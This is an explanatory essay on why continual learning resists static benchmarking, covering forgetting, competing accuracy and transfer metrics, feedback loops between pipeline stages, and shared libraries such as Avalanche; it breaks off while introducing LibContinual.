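# Why continual learning resists benchmark-driven research: dependent pipeline stages and results that cannot be compared

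## Static benchmarks and learning from a stream

Continual learning is the study of machine learning systems that keep learning from a stream of data that changes over time. One example is a camera system that must learn to recognise new products every month without forgetting the old ones. In most other areas of machine learning, researchers measure progress by training competing methods on the same fixed dataset and ranking them by a single score. Continual learning researchers have largely kept this habit, but two of their papers can use the same images and report a metric of the same name, and still give results that cannot sensibly be compared.

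### How a static benchmark works

A static benchmark is a fixed dataset, permanently divided into parts, on which researchers rank methods by a single score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list its components as a learning problem, a standard dataset with its division, a metric and a public leaderboard. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) uses the word "benchmark" only for a dataset and metric that a research community has adopted as a shared way to compare methods.

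The dataset usually has three parts. Researchers fit the model to the training data and use the validation data to choose settings, such as how far each training step moves the model's parameters. They then test the finished model on data they haven't used for either purpose.

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is the best-known static benchmark. The version that its annual challenge used from 2012 to 2014 had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images across 1,000 classes. Entrants received the test images without labels and sent their predictions to a server for scoring. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that the organisers froze this subset while the full collection kept growing.

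Because the data is fixed, a team can train two networks that differ only in their architecture and attribute the difference in test accuracy to the architecture, apart from random variation between runs. Generalizing that result to new images requires further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three sufficient conditions: the test data is independent of the model, there is enough of it, and it consists of independent draws from one unchanging distribution, which a changing stream does not provide.

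Benchmark-driven research worked well on ImageNet. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points, and reported error rates fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Researchers reused the test set for years and kept the designs that happened to score well on it, which might have spoiled it as a test. To check, Recht and colleagues collected new images in 2019 with the original procedure. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images but ranked in the same order, so the rankings deserve more trust than the absolute scores.

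Even with fixed data, a winning entry often differs from the previous winner in several ways at once, so researchers have to run the versions in between to learn which change helped. A static benchmark makes those runs possible, which has allowed a division of labour. In *CLEVA-Compass*, Mundt, Lang and colleagues (2021) describe one line of work that varies models and optimisers on given data, and another that varies the selection of data for given models. In continual learning, they argue, the steps become "inherently codependent and inseparable", because data, model and test all change together.

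### Forgetting, and the main remedies

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines continual learning as learning incrementally from a non-stationary stream. A non-stationary stream is an ordered sequence of data whose distribution changes over time. To learn incrementally, the learner should add new knowledge without overwriting the old. It usually has little or no access to data from earlier in the stream.

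Ordinary neural networks do badly under these conditions. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error on the current data. The same parameters store what the network learned before, so adjusting them to fit new data can erase it. This loss of earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small adjustments would mostly cancel out, but experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and by Ratcliff in 1990, showed drastic losses after even a little training on new data. The same network can learn both sets of data if it sees them mixed together, so lack of capacity is not the cause. Companies usually deal with the problem by periodically retraining the whole network from scratch, which takes a lot of computation.

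Freezing a network easily prevents forgetting. A frozen network has perfect stability (the ability to keep old knowledge) but no plasticity (the ability to acquire new knowledge). The two compete in a network with shared parameters, and most methods compromise between them. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) argues that researchers have studied stability closely but often treat plasticity as an afterthought.

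The methods fall into a few families, which many published systems combine.

- Replay, perhaps the most widely used, keeps some earlier examples in a buffer and mixes them into the training on new data.
- Regularisation adds a penalty for changing parameters that seem important to earlier tasks.
- Distillation penalises changes in the network's outputs, so that the updated network still gives roughly the old network's answers on chosen inputs.
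- Model expansion adds new components for new tasks, often after freezing the old ones.
- Methods built on a pretrained model leave a large, already trained network mostly frozen and either train small extra inputs that steer it (prompts) or store an average internal representation of each class (a prototype) and assign each image to the nearest one.

*iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) presented an influential early system that combined replay, distillation and prototypes, though it trained its network from scratch. In its experiments on 100 classes, the buffer held at most 2,000 images, which left 20 per class by the end. The families of methods also have different requirements. Replay needs storage and permission to keep old data, while expansion needs a network that can grow.

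### Cutting a dataset into tasks

Most continual-learning benchmarks are static datasets divided into parts. According to *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues, 2025), the dominant approach is to split a classification dataset into tasks, each with its own classes, which the learner trains on one after another. Researchers choose this approach because it is simple, transparent and easy to reproduce. Other benchmarks create new tasks by transforming the images, for instance by rotating them or shuffling their pixels, or by using several datasets in sequence.

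A dataset can be split into a stream in many ways. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in 100 classes, each image 32 pixels square. Rebuffi and colleagues put the classes in a fixed random order and presented them 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 at a time, with 70 passes over the data at each step. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, split the same dataset into 20 tasks of five classes and let the learner see each example only once. Both setups are reasonable, but they pose different problems. Even within the first study, the iCaRL method's average accuracy was 57.0% when the classes arrived two at a time and 68.6% when they arrived 50 at a time.

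Researchers must also choose what the learner knows at test time. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) distinguishes three ways of presenting the same tasks. For example, the learner might meet the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset in five pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9.

- In the task-incremental scenario the learner receives the identity of the pair along with each test image, and only has to choose between, say, 8 and 9.
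- In the domain-incremental scenario it does not know the pair, but the question is the same for every pair, for example whether the digit is even or odd.
- In the class-incremental scenario it does not know the pair and must name the digit, out of all ten.

Random guessing scores 50% in the first two scenarios and 10% in the third, but the scenarios also differ in what the learner has to do. In the task-incremental scenario, keeping a separate network for each task prevents forgetting entirely, so the challenge is to do better than that by sharing knowledge between tasks. In the class-incremental scenario, the learner has to tell a 1 from a 7 without ever having seen the two together. van de Ven and colleagues note that this is why parameter regularisation, which has had some success in the first two scenarios, often struggles in the third. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry,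 Dokania and colleagues, 2018) describes an extreme case in which each task holds a single class, so knowing the task is enough to know the answer.

### The accuracy matrix and what people compute from it

On a static benchmark one model gets one test score. A continual learner gets a new score on every task each time it learns something. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed recording them in a matrix, where R(i,j) is the test accuracy on task j after training on task i. The rows follow the learner through time, and each column follows one task. Here is an invented run over three tasks of equal size, in per cent:

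| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90 | | |
| After training on task 2 | 70 | 88 | |
| After training on task 3 | 60 | 75 | 85 |

Final average accuracy is the mean of the last row. With T tasks, it is the sum of R(T,j) over all j, divided by T. In this run it is (60 + 75 + 85) / 3, or 73.3.

Average incremental accuracy, which Rebuffi and colleagues introduced, takes the mean of each row over the tasks seen so far and then averages those means. The row means are 90, 79 and 73.3, which average 80.8. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) attributes the metric's popularity in class-incremental work to the wish to follow accuracy through the whole sequence and not only at the end. But the metric gives the first row, when the learner knew one task and had nothing to forget, as much weight as the last.

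One run therefore has two "average accuracies", 7.5 points apart, and papers do not name them consistently. *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) uses "average accuracy" for the mean of the last row and notes that some papers call this "last accuracy". *Rethinking Class-Incremental Learning from a Dynamic Imbalanced Learning Perspective* (2024) uses "average accuracy" for the mean over all steps. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022) defines plain "accuracy" as the mean of every entry on and below the diagonal, which would be 78.0 here. When tasks differ in size, the result also depends on how they are weighted, and *Class-incremental learning* (2020) weights them by their number of classes.

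The choice of formula can decide which method ranks higher on the same results. A second, steadier method might have rows of 80; 76, 78; and 74, 74, 76. Its final average accuracy would be 74.7, better than the first method's 73.3, but its average incremental accuracy would be 77.2, worse than the first method's 80.8.

The published results for iCaRL combine several such differences. Rebuffi and colleagues reported 61.2% on CIFAR-100 in steps of five classes. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato reported 50.0% for the same method, also with twenty tasks of five classes but with a somewhat larger buffer of 2,560 images. The first figure is an average over steps, and the second is an average taken at the end of training. The network and the number of passes over the data also differ, so the 11-point gap is not evidence about iCaRL itself.

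An average score also doesn't show how a learner reached it. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a learner with 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same mean as one with the scores reversed, though the former forgot the first task and the latter never learned the second. The diagnostic metrics are needed to distinguish such cases.

Forgetting on a task is the learner's best earlier accuracy minus its final accuracy. In the example, accuracy falls from 90 to 60 on task 1 and from 88 to 75 on task 2. The losses are 30 and 13, so mean forgetting is 21.5. The mean excludes the last task because the learner has had no time to forget it.

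Backward transfer, as originally defined, is the mean of R(T,j) − R(j,j) over the earlier tasks, where R(T,j) is the final accuracy on task j and R(j,j) is the accuracy just after training on it. Here it is −21.5, which is forgetting with the sign reversed, because accuracy on each task was highest right after training on that task. The two measures differ in magnitude when a later task temporarily improves accuracy on an earlier one. Chaudhry and colleagues, who proposed the forgetting measure, give the example of a task whose accuracy runs 70, 80, 60, 50. Its forgetting is 30 (80 − 50) and its backward transfer is −20 (50 − 70).

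Papers also use this name for several formulas. *FreeMOCA* (2026) averages the change over every later step instead of using only the last, which gives −21.0 for the run in the table. *The CLEAR Benchmark* skips the subtraction and averages the entries below the diagonal, which gives +68.3.

Forward transfer is meant to capture how earlier learning affects later tasks, but its definitions measure different things. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure the head start a learner has before training on a task. They take its accuracy at that point and subtract the accuracy of an untrained network. This requires entries above the diagonal, which the table lacks because many experimenters never collect them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning*, measure the benefit that remains after training on the task. They take the accuracy just after that training and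 subtract the accuracy of a fresh network trained on that task alone. If fresh networks reached 86 and 84 on tasks 2 and 3, forward transfer in the example would be (2 + 1) / 2, or 1.5, by this definition.

A fall in accuracy also may not be the right definition of forgetting. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) treats forgetting as a loss of information in the learner, which is distinct from success on a task. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* argues that a low score on an old task need not mean a catastrophic loss, and proposes measuring how quickly a model adapts to a task. The standard matrix cannot show that speed because its rows record the learner only at the end of each task.

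## How the stages of the pipeline come to depend on one another

Every entry in an accuracy matrix depends on decisions made before the test, such as which data arrived, how much of it the learner could store and which images it had to classify. On a static benchmark, the organisers make most of these decisions once, for everyone. Mundt and colleagues argue that when data arrive as a stream, these decisions recur, and that each one affects the others.

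"CLEVA-Compass" starts from a diagram of the machine learning workflow in Google Cloud's guides for developers. The workflow has six steps: prepare the data, code the model, train and tune it, deploy it, monitor its predictions and manage its versions. Beside each step, the paper lists the questions that arise on a static benchmark and the additional ones that arise when data comes in a stream.

### What a stream reopens at each stage

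The camera system described earlier has to learn new products every month. With a static dataset, its developers would decide once how many photographs to collect, how varied these should be and how to clean them. Because the data arrive as a stream, they have to choose every month which photographs to label, which to store and in what order to train on them. They also have to judge whether a change in the images means a new product, a new lamp above the shelf or a faulty lens. Mundt and colleagues list data selection and ordering, similarity between tasks, noise and distribution shifts as questions of this kind.

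Model design is simpler when the number of classes is known. The developers pick an architecture, including its built-in assumptions about images, and keep it. When the data arrives as a stream, they may have to extend the network later and work out which parameters are used for which products. When to extend it depends on the data. The existing network may be able to learn a new flavour of a familiar drink, but it may need extending when the products change from packaged goods to loose fruit.

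To train a model on a static benchmark, developers need a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), an optimiser and some settings, and they can train until the model stops improving. A continual learner also needs rules for how strongly to protect old knowledge, which parameters to update and whether to learn from each photograph immediately or wait for a batch. Deciding when to stop is also harder, because the extra passes that improve the model on March's products may erase what it learned about February's.

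The test set also has to change as the shop adds and discontinues products. Between updates, customers show the camera items it hasn't been trained to recognise. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Mundt, Hong and colleagues, 2020) criticises the usual "closed world" assumption that a deployed model receives only data from the distribution it trained on, since neural networks often give confident wrong answers to unfamiliar inputs. How the developers choose to evaluate these inputs also affects the training data. They can count an unfamiliar carton as an error, which lowers the score, or let the camera set it aside for labelling, which adds it to next month's training data.

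Benchmark experiments usually end before deployment. The developers of a static model save it once and make it run on the shop's computers. A continual learner needs a release schedule, a way to send updates to every shop and a record of the optimiser's internal state, so that training can resume where it stopped. New versions may also have to remain compatible with old ones. According to *Continual Learning in Practice* (2019), releasing a better model can become too risky when other systems have adjusted to the old one. For example, a stock-ordering program that corrects for bottles the camera misses would order too many once the camera stopped missing them.

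### How one round affects the next

The stages depend on one another because the result of each round helps determine the conditions of the next. More decisions alone would make the research laborious, but the stages could still be separated.

The loop begins when the current model influences which data its developers keep or label. The iCaRL method uses the current network's internal representations to choose which images go into the buffer. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, recommends a cycle in which developers find gaps in a deployed robot's abilities and collect data to fill them. If a robot's grip keeps slipping, they record more examples of contact and recovery, but they would collect different data for a robot with a different weakness.

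In active learning, a model repeatedly picks the unlabelled examples likely to teach it most, often those it is least sure about, and people label them. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) tested how well data picked by one model work for training another. On one task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, a recurrent network reached 87.6% accuracy when trained on data it had picked itself, 86.7% on a random sample of the same size and 85.8% on data picked by a convolutional network. The convolutional network, however, did slightly better when trained on the recurrent network's choices (88.6%) than on its own (88.4%).

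Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, ran a similar check on three pretrained language models. In 72 configurations, one model picked the data and another trained on them. The second model did significantly better than with random data in 40 cases and significantly worse in 17. When the same model did both jobs, it did worse than with random data in only 2 of 36 cases. Most of the harm occurred early, and when the researchers left the first 500 selected examples out of the comparison, the number of significantly worse cases fell from 17 to 5. The tie between a model and the data it picks is therefore real, but it varies in strength and can fade as data accumulate. Both studies drew on a fixed pool, so an example that the model passed over remained available, whereas a continual learner may never again see an image it discards.

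In the second step, the chosen data change the model. In the third, the developers test the new version, often on data that have also changed. For example, Cursor Tab, a tool that predicts a programmer's next edit, displays a prediction only when the model is confident enough. Its maker, Cursor, records which suggestions users accept, trains on those records and releases new versions throughout the day. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, report that this training produced 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the second figure is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The benefit was having fewer unwanted suggestions to dismiss. Developers cannot see this from the acceptance rate alone, because each version selects the suggestions that users judge.

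The deployed model can affect the data that arrive next, which makes the pipeline a loop. Behdin and colleagues call this "action-induced non-stationarity" and give the example of the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose matching system learns from the outcomes of its own decisions. Sending a driver to a passenger moves the driver, which changes the matches available afterwards. The effect can also be indirect. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) describes a web page on which one model selects products and another selects reviews. Improving either model changes what users click on, and so changes the other model's data.

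A prediction is "performative" if it alters what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on such predictions, writes the last link of the loop as a function D(θ), where θ is the model's parameters and D(θ) is the distribution of data that developers encounter after deploying the model. Parameters that were best for the original data are probably no longer best for D(θ).

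Because the stages form a loop, a small change in one spreads to all of them. Suppose the camera's developers store 30 photographs per product instead of 20. The next version makes different mistakes, so they label different photographs, and the version after that trains on different data. After a year, two teams that began with the same network and differed only in this setting may have different training sets, different test sets and customers with different habits.

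In most continual-learning benchmarks, the model's performance does not affect which tasks come next. When researchers split CIFAR-100 into twenty tasks, the sixth arrives no matter how the model did on the fifth. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) makes the same simplification in its definition of a stream. A schedule of weights determines how likely each family of tasks is at each moment, and the learner's answers do not change it. The learner tries to maximise its average performance over the whole stream. Such experiments still include the ties between stored data, model and test, but they cannot show how a learner copes with changes it caused.

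### A test of whether methods and set-ups separate

Mundt and colleagues argue by example. They propose a chart for disclosing differences between set-ups, but they do not define "inseparable" formally or measure how much the stages interact. The word is too strong if taken literally. If two methods run on the same stream, with the same storage and the same test, the difference between their scores is a valid result for that set-up, but it might not be similar in another one.

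A simple model makes this doubt testable, though it does not come from their paper. Suppose that every score is the sum of two parts:

score = a(method) + b(set-up)

Suppose a method's score is the sum of two parts, what the method contributes and how easy or hard the set-up is for every method. Subtracting the scores of two methods in the same set-up cancels the second part, so the gap between them is the same in every set-up. Researchers could then measure that gap once, in whichever set-up needed the fewest resources.

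For example, suppose method A scores 70 and method B scores 65 in one set-up. If B scores 50 in a harder one, the model predicts 55 for A. If A scores 51 instead, the model is wrong because the gap has shrunk from 5 points to 1, but A still ranks first. A score of 47 would also reverse the ranking.

Stable rankings therefore require much less than additivity, since the gap between two methods can grow or shrink as long as it does not change sign. A ranking reversal shows that neither holds. It is also a more robust finding than a failure of additivity alone, which can depend on the scale. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a gap of 10 points has to shrink in any set-up where the weaker method scores 95%, but the gap might be constant on another scale. A reversal remains on any scale where more accurate methods score higher, because such a scale keeps the methods in the same order within each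 set-up.

Both tests require repeated runs, because chance alone will sometimes swap the ranking of two nearly equal methods. They also require that both methods can run in both set-ups, which is not always possible. For example, where a law forbids a company to keep old customer data, a method that replays stored examples cannot run and so has no score.

When Recht and colleagues retested models from ImageNet, a static benchmark, on new images, some models lost slightly more accuracy than others, but their ranking held. In continual learning, even the ranking can change. For example, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) found in *ContinualDrive* that conclusions about the same trained driving models could reverse depending on how the models were tested.

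### A worked example: which old data to replay

Replay shows how a reversal can occur without any noise. In an example with invented figures, two versions of the shop camera differ only in which stored photographs they train on again. The first uses balanced replay, which gives old and new products equal weight, and recognises 80% of old products and 60% of new ones. The second uses recency-weighted replay, which favours recent photographs, and recognises 50% of old products and 85% of new ones.

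Let w be the share of the camera's use that involves new products. Balanced replay scores 80(1 − w) + 60w, or 80 − 20w. Recency-weighted replay scores 50(1 − w) + 85w, or 50 + 35w.

| Share of use on new products | Balanced replay | Recency-weighted replay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76 | 57 | +19 |
| 50% | 70 | 67.5 | +2.5 |
| 80% | 64 | 78 | −14 |

The gap is 30 − 55w, so balanced replay is better when the share w is below about 0.55, and recency-weighted replay is better when it is above. Developers choose the replay rule in the data and training stages, but w is determined by deployment, so they need to know something about w before they can choose. Using an unweighted average over old and new products doesn't avoid this problem, because it assumes that w is 0.5.

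Researchers can greatly reduce the difficulty by publishing the two accuracies separately, so that each shop can apply its own value of w. This works only if w does not depend on which version the shop installs. Suppose w starts at 0.5, and the recency-weighted camera misreads so many old products that the staff begin to enter those by hand. The camera then scans fewer old products, so w rises to 0.8. The camera's score climbs from 67.5 to 78, although its parameters have not changed.

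*Performative Prediction* (2023) offers a way to break down such a score. It writes a model's total error after deployment as its error on the data from before its release plus the change in error that results when the model shifts the data. A model can therefore do well by fitting the earlier data or by steering the data towards a distribution on which it does better. In the example, the error on the earlier data is 32.5% and the shift lowers it by 10.5 points, to 22%.

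This can mislead two shops in opposite directions. The shop that installed balanced replay still has w at 0.5, and when it tests both versions on its own data, balanced replay scores higher, by 70 to 67.5. The shop that installed recency-weighted replay has w at 0.8, and when it runs the same comparison on its own data, recency-weighted replay scores higher, by 78 to 64. Both calculations are correct, and each supports the version already in use. The second shop's camera appears to have improved because its staff do extra work, which neither calculation includes.

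### Are static pipelines just as entangled?

Mundt and colleagues concede that the steps of the ordinary workflow are "already partially intertwined". A sceptic could reply that streams only increase this existing dependence, and that researchers have done well with benchmarks despite it.

This objection has good support in work on technical debt, the future maintenance costs that engineers take on when they build something quickly. Sculley and colleagues, who worked at Google, summarise their experience as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input shift, the model may change how it uses all the others. The same applies to changes in settings, sampling methods and data selection, whether the model retrains in batches or learns continuously. When several models vote on an answer, making one of them more accurate may even make the group less accurate, if its remaining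 errors now coincide more often with those of the others.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) takes the objection further. It criticises the metaphor of debt for implying that engineers could pay it off and have a clean system, and treats feedback loops and dependence on data as inherent to applied machine learning. On this view, the pipeline stages that static benchmarks isolate were never really separate.

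Much of this evidence, though, comes from live products rather than fixed datasets. Sculley and colleagues describe feedback loops as a feature of live systems that update over time. Such systems are effectively continual learners, so their feedback loops support the argument of Mundt and colleagues at least as much as they count against it.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) provides a better test of the objection because it covers ordinary benchmarks. The five tasks included image classification and predicting how peptides bind to an immune protein. For each source of random variation in training, the researchers ran the task 200 times, varying only that source. Resampling the data caused the largest variation in scores. The random initial values of the parameters generally caused less than half as much variance. The sources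 were not independent, so adding up their separate effects did not give the total. The total variation was about as large as the typical improvement from one published method to the next.

A fixed test set does not perfectly isolate a method's contribution. Bouthillier and colleagues note that researchers fix the training and test sets to compare methods on equal terms, but they recommend drawing many different splits, since the aim is to learn about the whole distribution and not just one sample from it. They showed that sources of chance variation interact, which makes a small gap between methods hard to detect. This does not establish a failure of additivity, which would mean that the true gap between two methods changes from one set-up to another.

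Static data also let them vary one source at a time in their study, because they could redraw the sample, retrain the model from scratch and still be working on the same problem. The best answer to the sceptic is that a fixed collection of photographs is enough to study image recognition, whereas studying adaptation to change requires an environment that changes. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) points out that static benchmarks also rest on the well-understood practice of holding back test data, even if researchers often use it in ways its guarantees do not cover. By contrast, there is little theory on how to design a valid benchmark that collects new data as models improve.

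Researchers can record a stream and replay it to every method. The recording keeps the order of the data, and a network that trains on it can still forget. For research on forgetting, then, the difference from a static benchmark is largely one of degree. There are more choices to make, and the early ones affect everything later, but researchers can hold them constant. A recording is inadequate for research on how a system handles the effects of its own outputs, because the recorded data followed from another model's outputs.

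Live systems have partial remedies for this. Sculley and colleagues suggest introducing some randomness, or shielding part of the data from the model's influence. The shop could label a random 2% of its photographs regardless of the camera's confidence score, which would give a fair estimate of accuracy on the products the camera photographs. The sample would still miss the old products that staff now enter by hand. Lyft ran extensive switchback experiments before full release, alternating between two algorithms in the same market and comparing the results.

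Fixed tests are useful in these loops too. Cursor trains another of its coding models, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version about every five hours. Before each release, it runs the model on fixed tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse. A company can use such tests to compare today's version with yesterday's, but they are much weaker evidence of whether its training method would beat a competitor's, because the competitor's model has learned from different users and has a different history.

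## The case for common scenarios and shared software

Unlike companies that train on their own users' reactions, academic researchers can all use the same data, and many think their results diverge for reasons they could correct. Papers often don't specify the scenario, each team writes its own code, and some assumptions are so common that nobody states them. On this view, researchers can agree to keep the stages of the pipeline fixed, as the organisers of ImageNet did, even if Mundt and colleagues are right that the stages affect one another.

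### Naming the scenario

By 2018, some papers had reported that elastic weight consolidation, a regularisation method, worked well, while others had reported that it failed badly. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, showed how both could be true. They split MNIST into the usual five pairs of digits and gave the network either separate outputs for each pair, which limit its answer to two digits, or shared outputs for all ten. Every method they tried did well with separate outputs. With shared outputs, elastic weight consolidation and the related variational continual learning recognised only the latest pair, while a method that replays artificially generated images made very few mistakes.

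Farquhar and Gal proposed five desiderata for experiments:

- Later tasks resemble earlier ones closely enough that the network sometimes confidently mistakes new images for old classes.
- All tasks share the same outputs.
- The learner does not know at test time which task an image belongs to.
- The learner cannot freely retrain on old tasks.
- There are more than two tasks.

They asked researchers either to meet these conditions or to say which ones they had dropped. Their own tests suggest that some conditions matter more than others. Allowing retraining did not hide the weakness of the regularisation methods, which still did badly when they could go through the five tasks several times. Stopping after two tasks did hide a difference, because variational continual learning with a small store of old examples fell behind the generative method only later in the sequence. Using a harder dataset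 did not make up for a poor design, since the methods with separate outputs still looked about equally good on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

Van de Ven and Tolias gave names to the different kinds of test. They introduced the task-, domain- and class-incremental scenarios in *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (2018), where they complained that papers did not always state which kind they had used. In *Three scenarios for continual learning* they ran the same methods on split MNIST in all three, with these average accuracies in per cent:

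| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection against forgetting | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 |
| Replay of generated images | 99.5 | 95.7 | 90.8 |

Elastic weight consolidation prevents nearly all forgetting in one scenario and almost none in another, even with the same images in the same order. In the second scenario it scores about 20%, the same as a network that recognises only the last two of ten digits. Two papers could therefore disagree about the method and both be correct, and readers could see why if each paper named its scenario.

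Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, independently arrived at a similar classification. They also suspected that researchers had tuned new methods more carefully than the simple baselines. In the task-incremental scenario, a penalty that treats all parameters as equally important reached 98.2% accuracy, against 97.7% for elastic weight consolidation. In the class-incremental scenario, replaying 1,100 randomly stored images reached 90.8%, close to the 91.2% for replaying generated images with the same storage. Storing each pixel in 8 bits instead of 32 fitted four times as many images into the same space and raised accuracy to 95.6%, higher than any of the published methods in their comparison.

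Studies that use the same scenario can still differ in how long they train and which settings they try, so their results may not be comparable. In the task-incremental scenario, the network without protection against forgetting scored 93.5% in the study by Hsu and colleagues and 87.2% in the study by van de Ven and Tolias. Both teams used two hidden layers of 400 units and the same optimiser with the same learning rate. But Hsu and colleagues trained for four passes over each task, or about 375 steps, while van de Ven and Tolias trained for 2,000 steps, which may have given the network more opportunity to forget. Van de Ven and Tolias also got better results from elastic weight consolidation than several earlier papers had in the same scenario, because they tried penalties several orders of magnitude stronger.

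The classifications have also grown. The original scenarios required clear boundaries between tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues explain that a later definition removed this requirement by classifying scenarios according to how the changing part of the data relates to the function the network must learn. Wang and colleagues add streams with blurred boundaries, continual pretraining and variants with scarce or missing labels, and note that recent work combines several of these. Lists of desiderata have grown too. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), about agents that learn by trial and error, lists ten and notes that two earlier lists had five and seven. Some critics consider such lists ill-posed. Even if the lists are sound, finer categories leave fewer published results to compare within each category.

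### What a library holds constant

Shared software can standardize details that a scenario's name leaves out. Avalanche and CL-Gym, two continual-learning libraries for the programming framework PyTorch, appeared in 2021. In the Avalanche paper, Lomonaco, Pellegrini and colleagues (2021) complained that researchers often wrote continual-learning algorithms from scratch, with different assumptions and benchmarks, and that even results on standard benchmarks were hard to reproduce. Mundt, van de Ven and Tolias were among the co-authors, so researchers can support shared software while doubting static benchmarks.

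The Avalanche library has modules for benchmarks, training, evaluation, models and logging. A user can request split MNIST by name, with a number of tasks and a random seed, and the library splits the dataset and delivers the parts in order. It provides a common training loop, ready-made methods, and functions that compute accuracy, forgetting, memory use and running time. Users can add methods to the loop as plug-ins. To test whether elastic weight consolidation improves replay, they can run the same script with and without one plug-in, and any bug in the data loading will affect both runs.

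The user still chooses the number of tasks, the network, the buffer size, the number of passes over the data, the metrics to report and whether the learner receives task labels. Lomonaco and colleagues left these choices open deliberately, because they thought a library "should not force any kind of convention" in a field that was changing quickly. Two teams can therefore run the same version of Avalanche on split MNIST with the same seed, and one can get 98.6% from elastic weight consolidation while the other gets 20.0%. The cause of the difference is at least easy to find, because it is an option in a script that both teams can publish.

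*Avalanche* (2023) describes the project, as of version 0.3.1, as the largest software library for deep continual learning, with more than fourteen research organisations involved.

### Nine replay methods in one codebase

*A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* (Soutif-Cormerais, Cossu and colleagues, 2023), a study built on Avalanche, is the best example of what shared code can achieve. It compared nine methods for online continual learning, in which data arrive a few images at a time and the learner can return only to those it has stored. All nine keep a buffer of old examples. The study split CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, into 20 tasks each. It gave every method the same small network, new images in batches of ten and 200 trials to tune its settings.

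On CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images, plain replay reached a final accuracy of 28.2%. Six of the eight other methods were within 2.2 points of it, and the best of them, replay combined with distillation, reached 30.4%. The same network trained on the images in random order reached only 35.3%. On TinyImageNet, a different method was the most accurate, and two methods that had matched plain replay on CIFAR-100 fell more than 4 points behind it.

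The order also depended on the size of the buffer. The following are final accuracies on CIFAR-100, in per cent, by number of stored images:

| Method | 500 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 15.7 | 28.2 | 34.9 |
| ER-ACE (replay with a modified loss) | 20.8 | 29.9 | 35.1 |
| Supervised Contrastive Replay | 13.2 | 28.3 | 43.5 |
| GDumb (retraining on the buffer alone) | 8.8 | 18.5 | 39.6 |

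Supervised Contrastive Replay trains a network to give similar internal representations to images of the same class. It did worse than plain replay with the smallest buffer and beat it by 8.6 points with the largest. If the methods had been tested in separate codebases, this lead would have seemed to come from its loss function. But the method drew 118 stored images at each training step, while the others drew ten. When Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues let plain replay draw 118 as well, its accuracy rose from 34.9% to 43.0%, which removed nearly all of the lead. They concluded that well-tuned replay is a very strong baseline and that no method is best on every metric and buffer size.

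They could also locate the remaining weakness by freezing each trained network and fitting a new final layer to it, using all the training data. On CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images, plain replay then reached 44.9%, almost the same as the 45.8% for the network trained on images in random order. The replay network had learned useful representations of the images, so most of its shortfall came from the final layer, which used them to classify the images.

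Some differences remained even in shared code. The version of Dark Experience Replay in the study needed an output layer of fixed size, which in effect gave it the final number of classes in advance, while most other methods added outputs as new classes arrived. Many networks also rescale their internal values using statistics from the current batch, which programmers can compute for new and stored images together or separately. The researchers used whichever option worked better for each method. This was reasonable, but a fair comparison could also mean giving every method identical settings. Most of the methods did share one setting, drawing ten stored images per step, and it held plain replay back.

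### LibContinual and three unstated assumptions

*LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer library that also covers methods built on large pretrained models. The user describes an experiment in a short configuration file, and separate modules handle the data, the model, the buffer and the training. It includes 19 methods from five families, counting two closely related replay methods as one.

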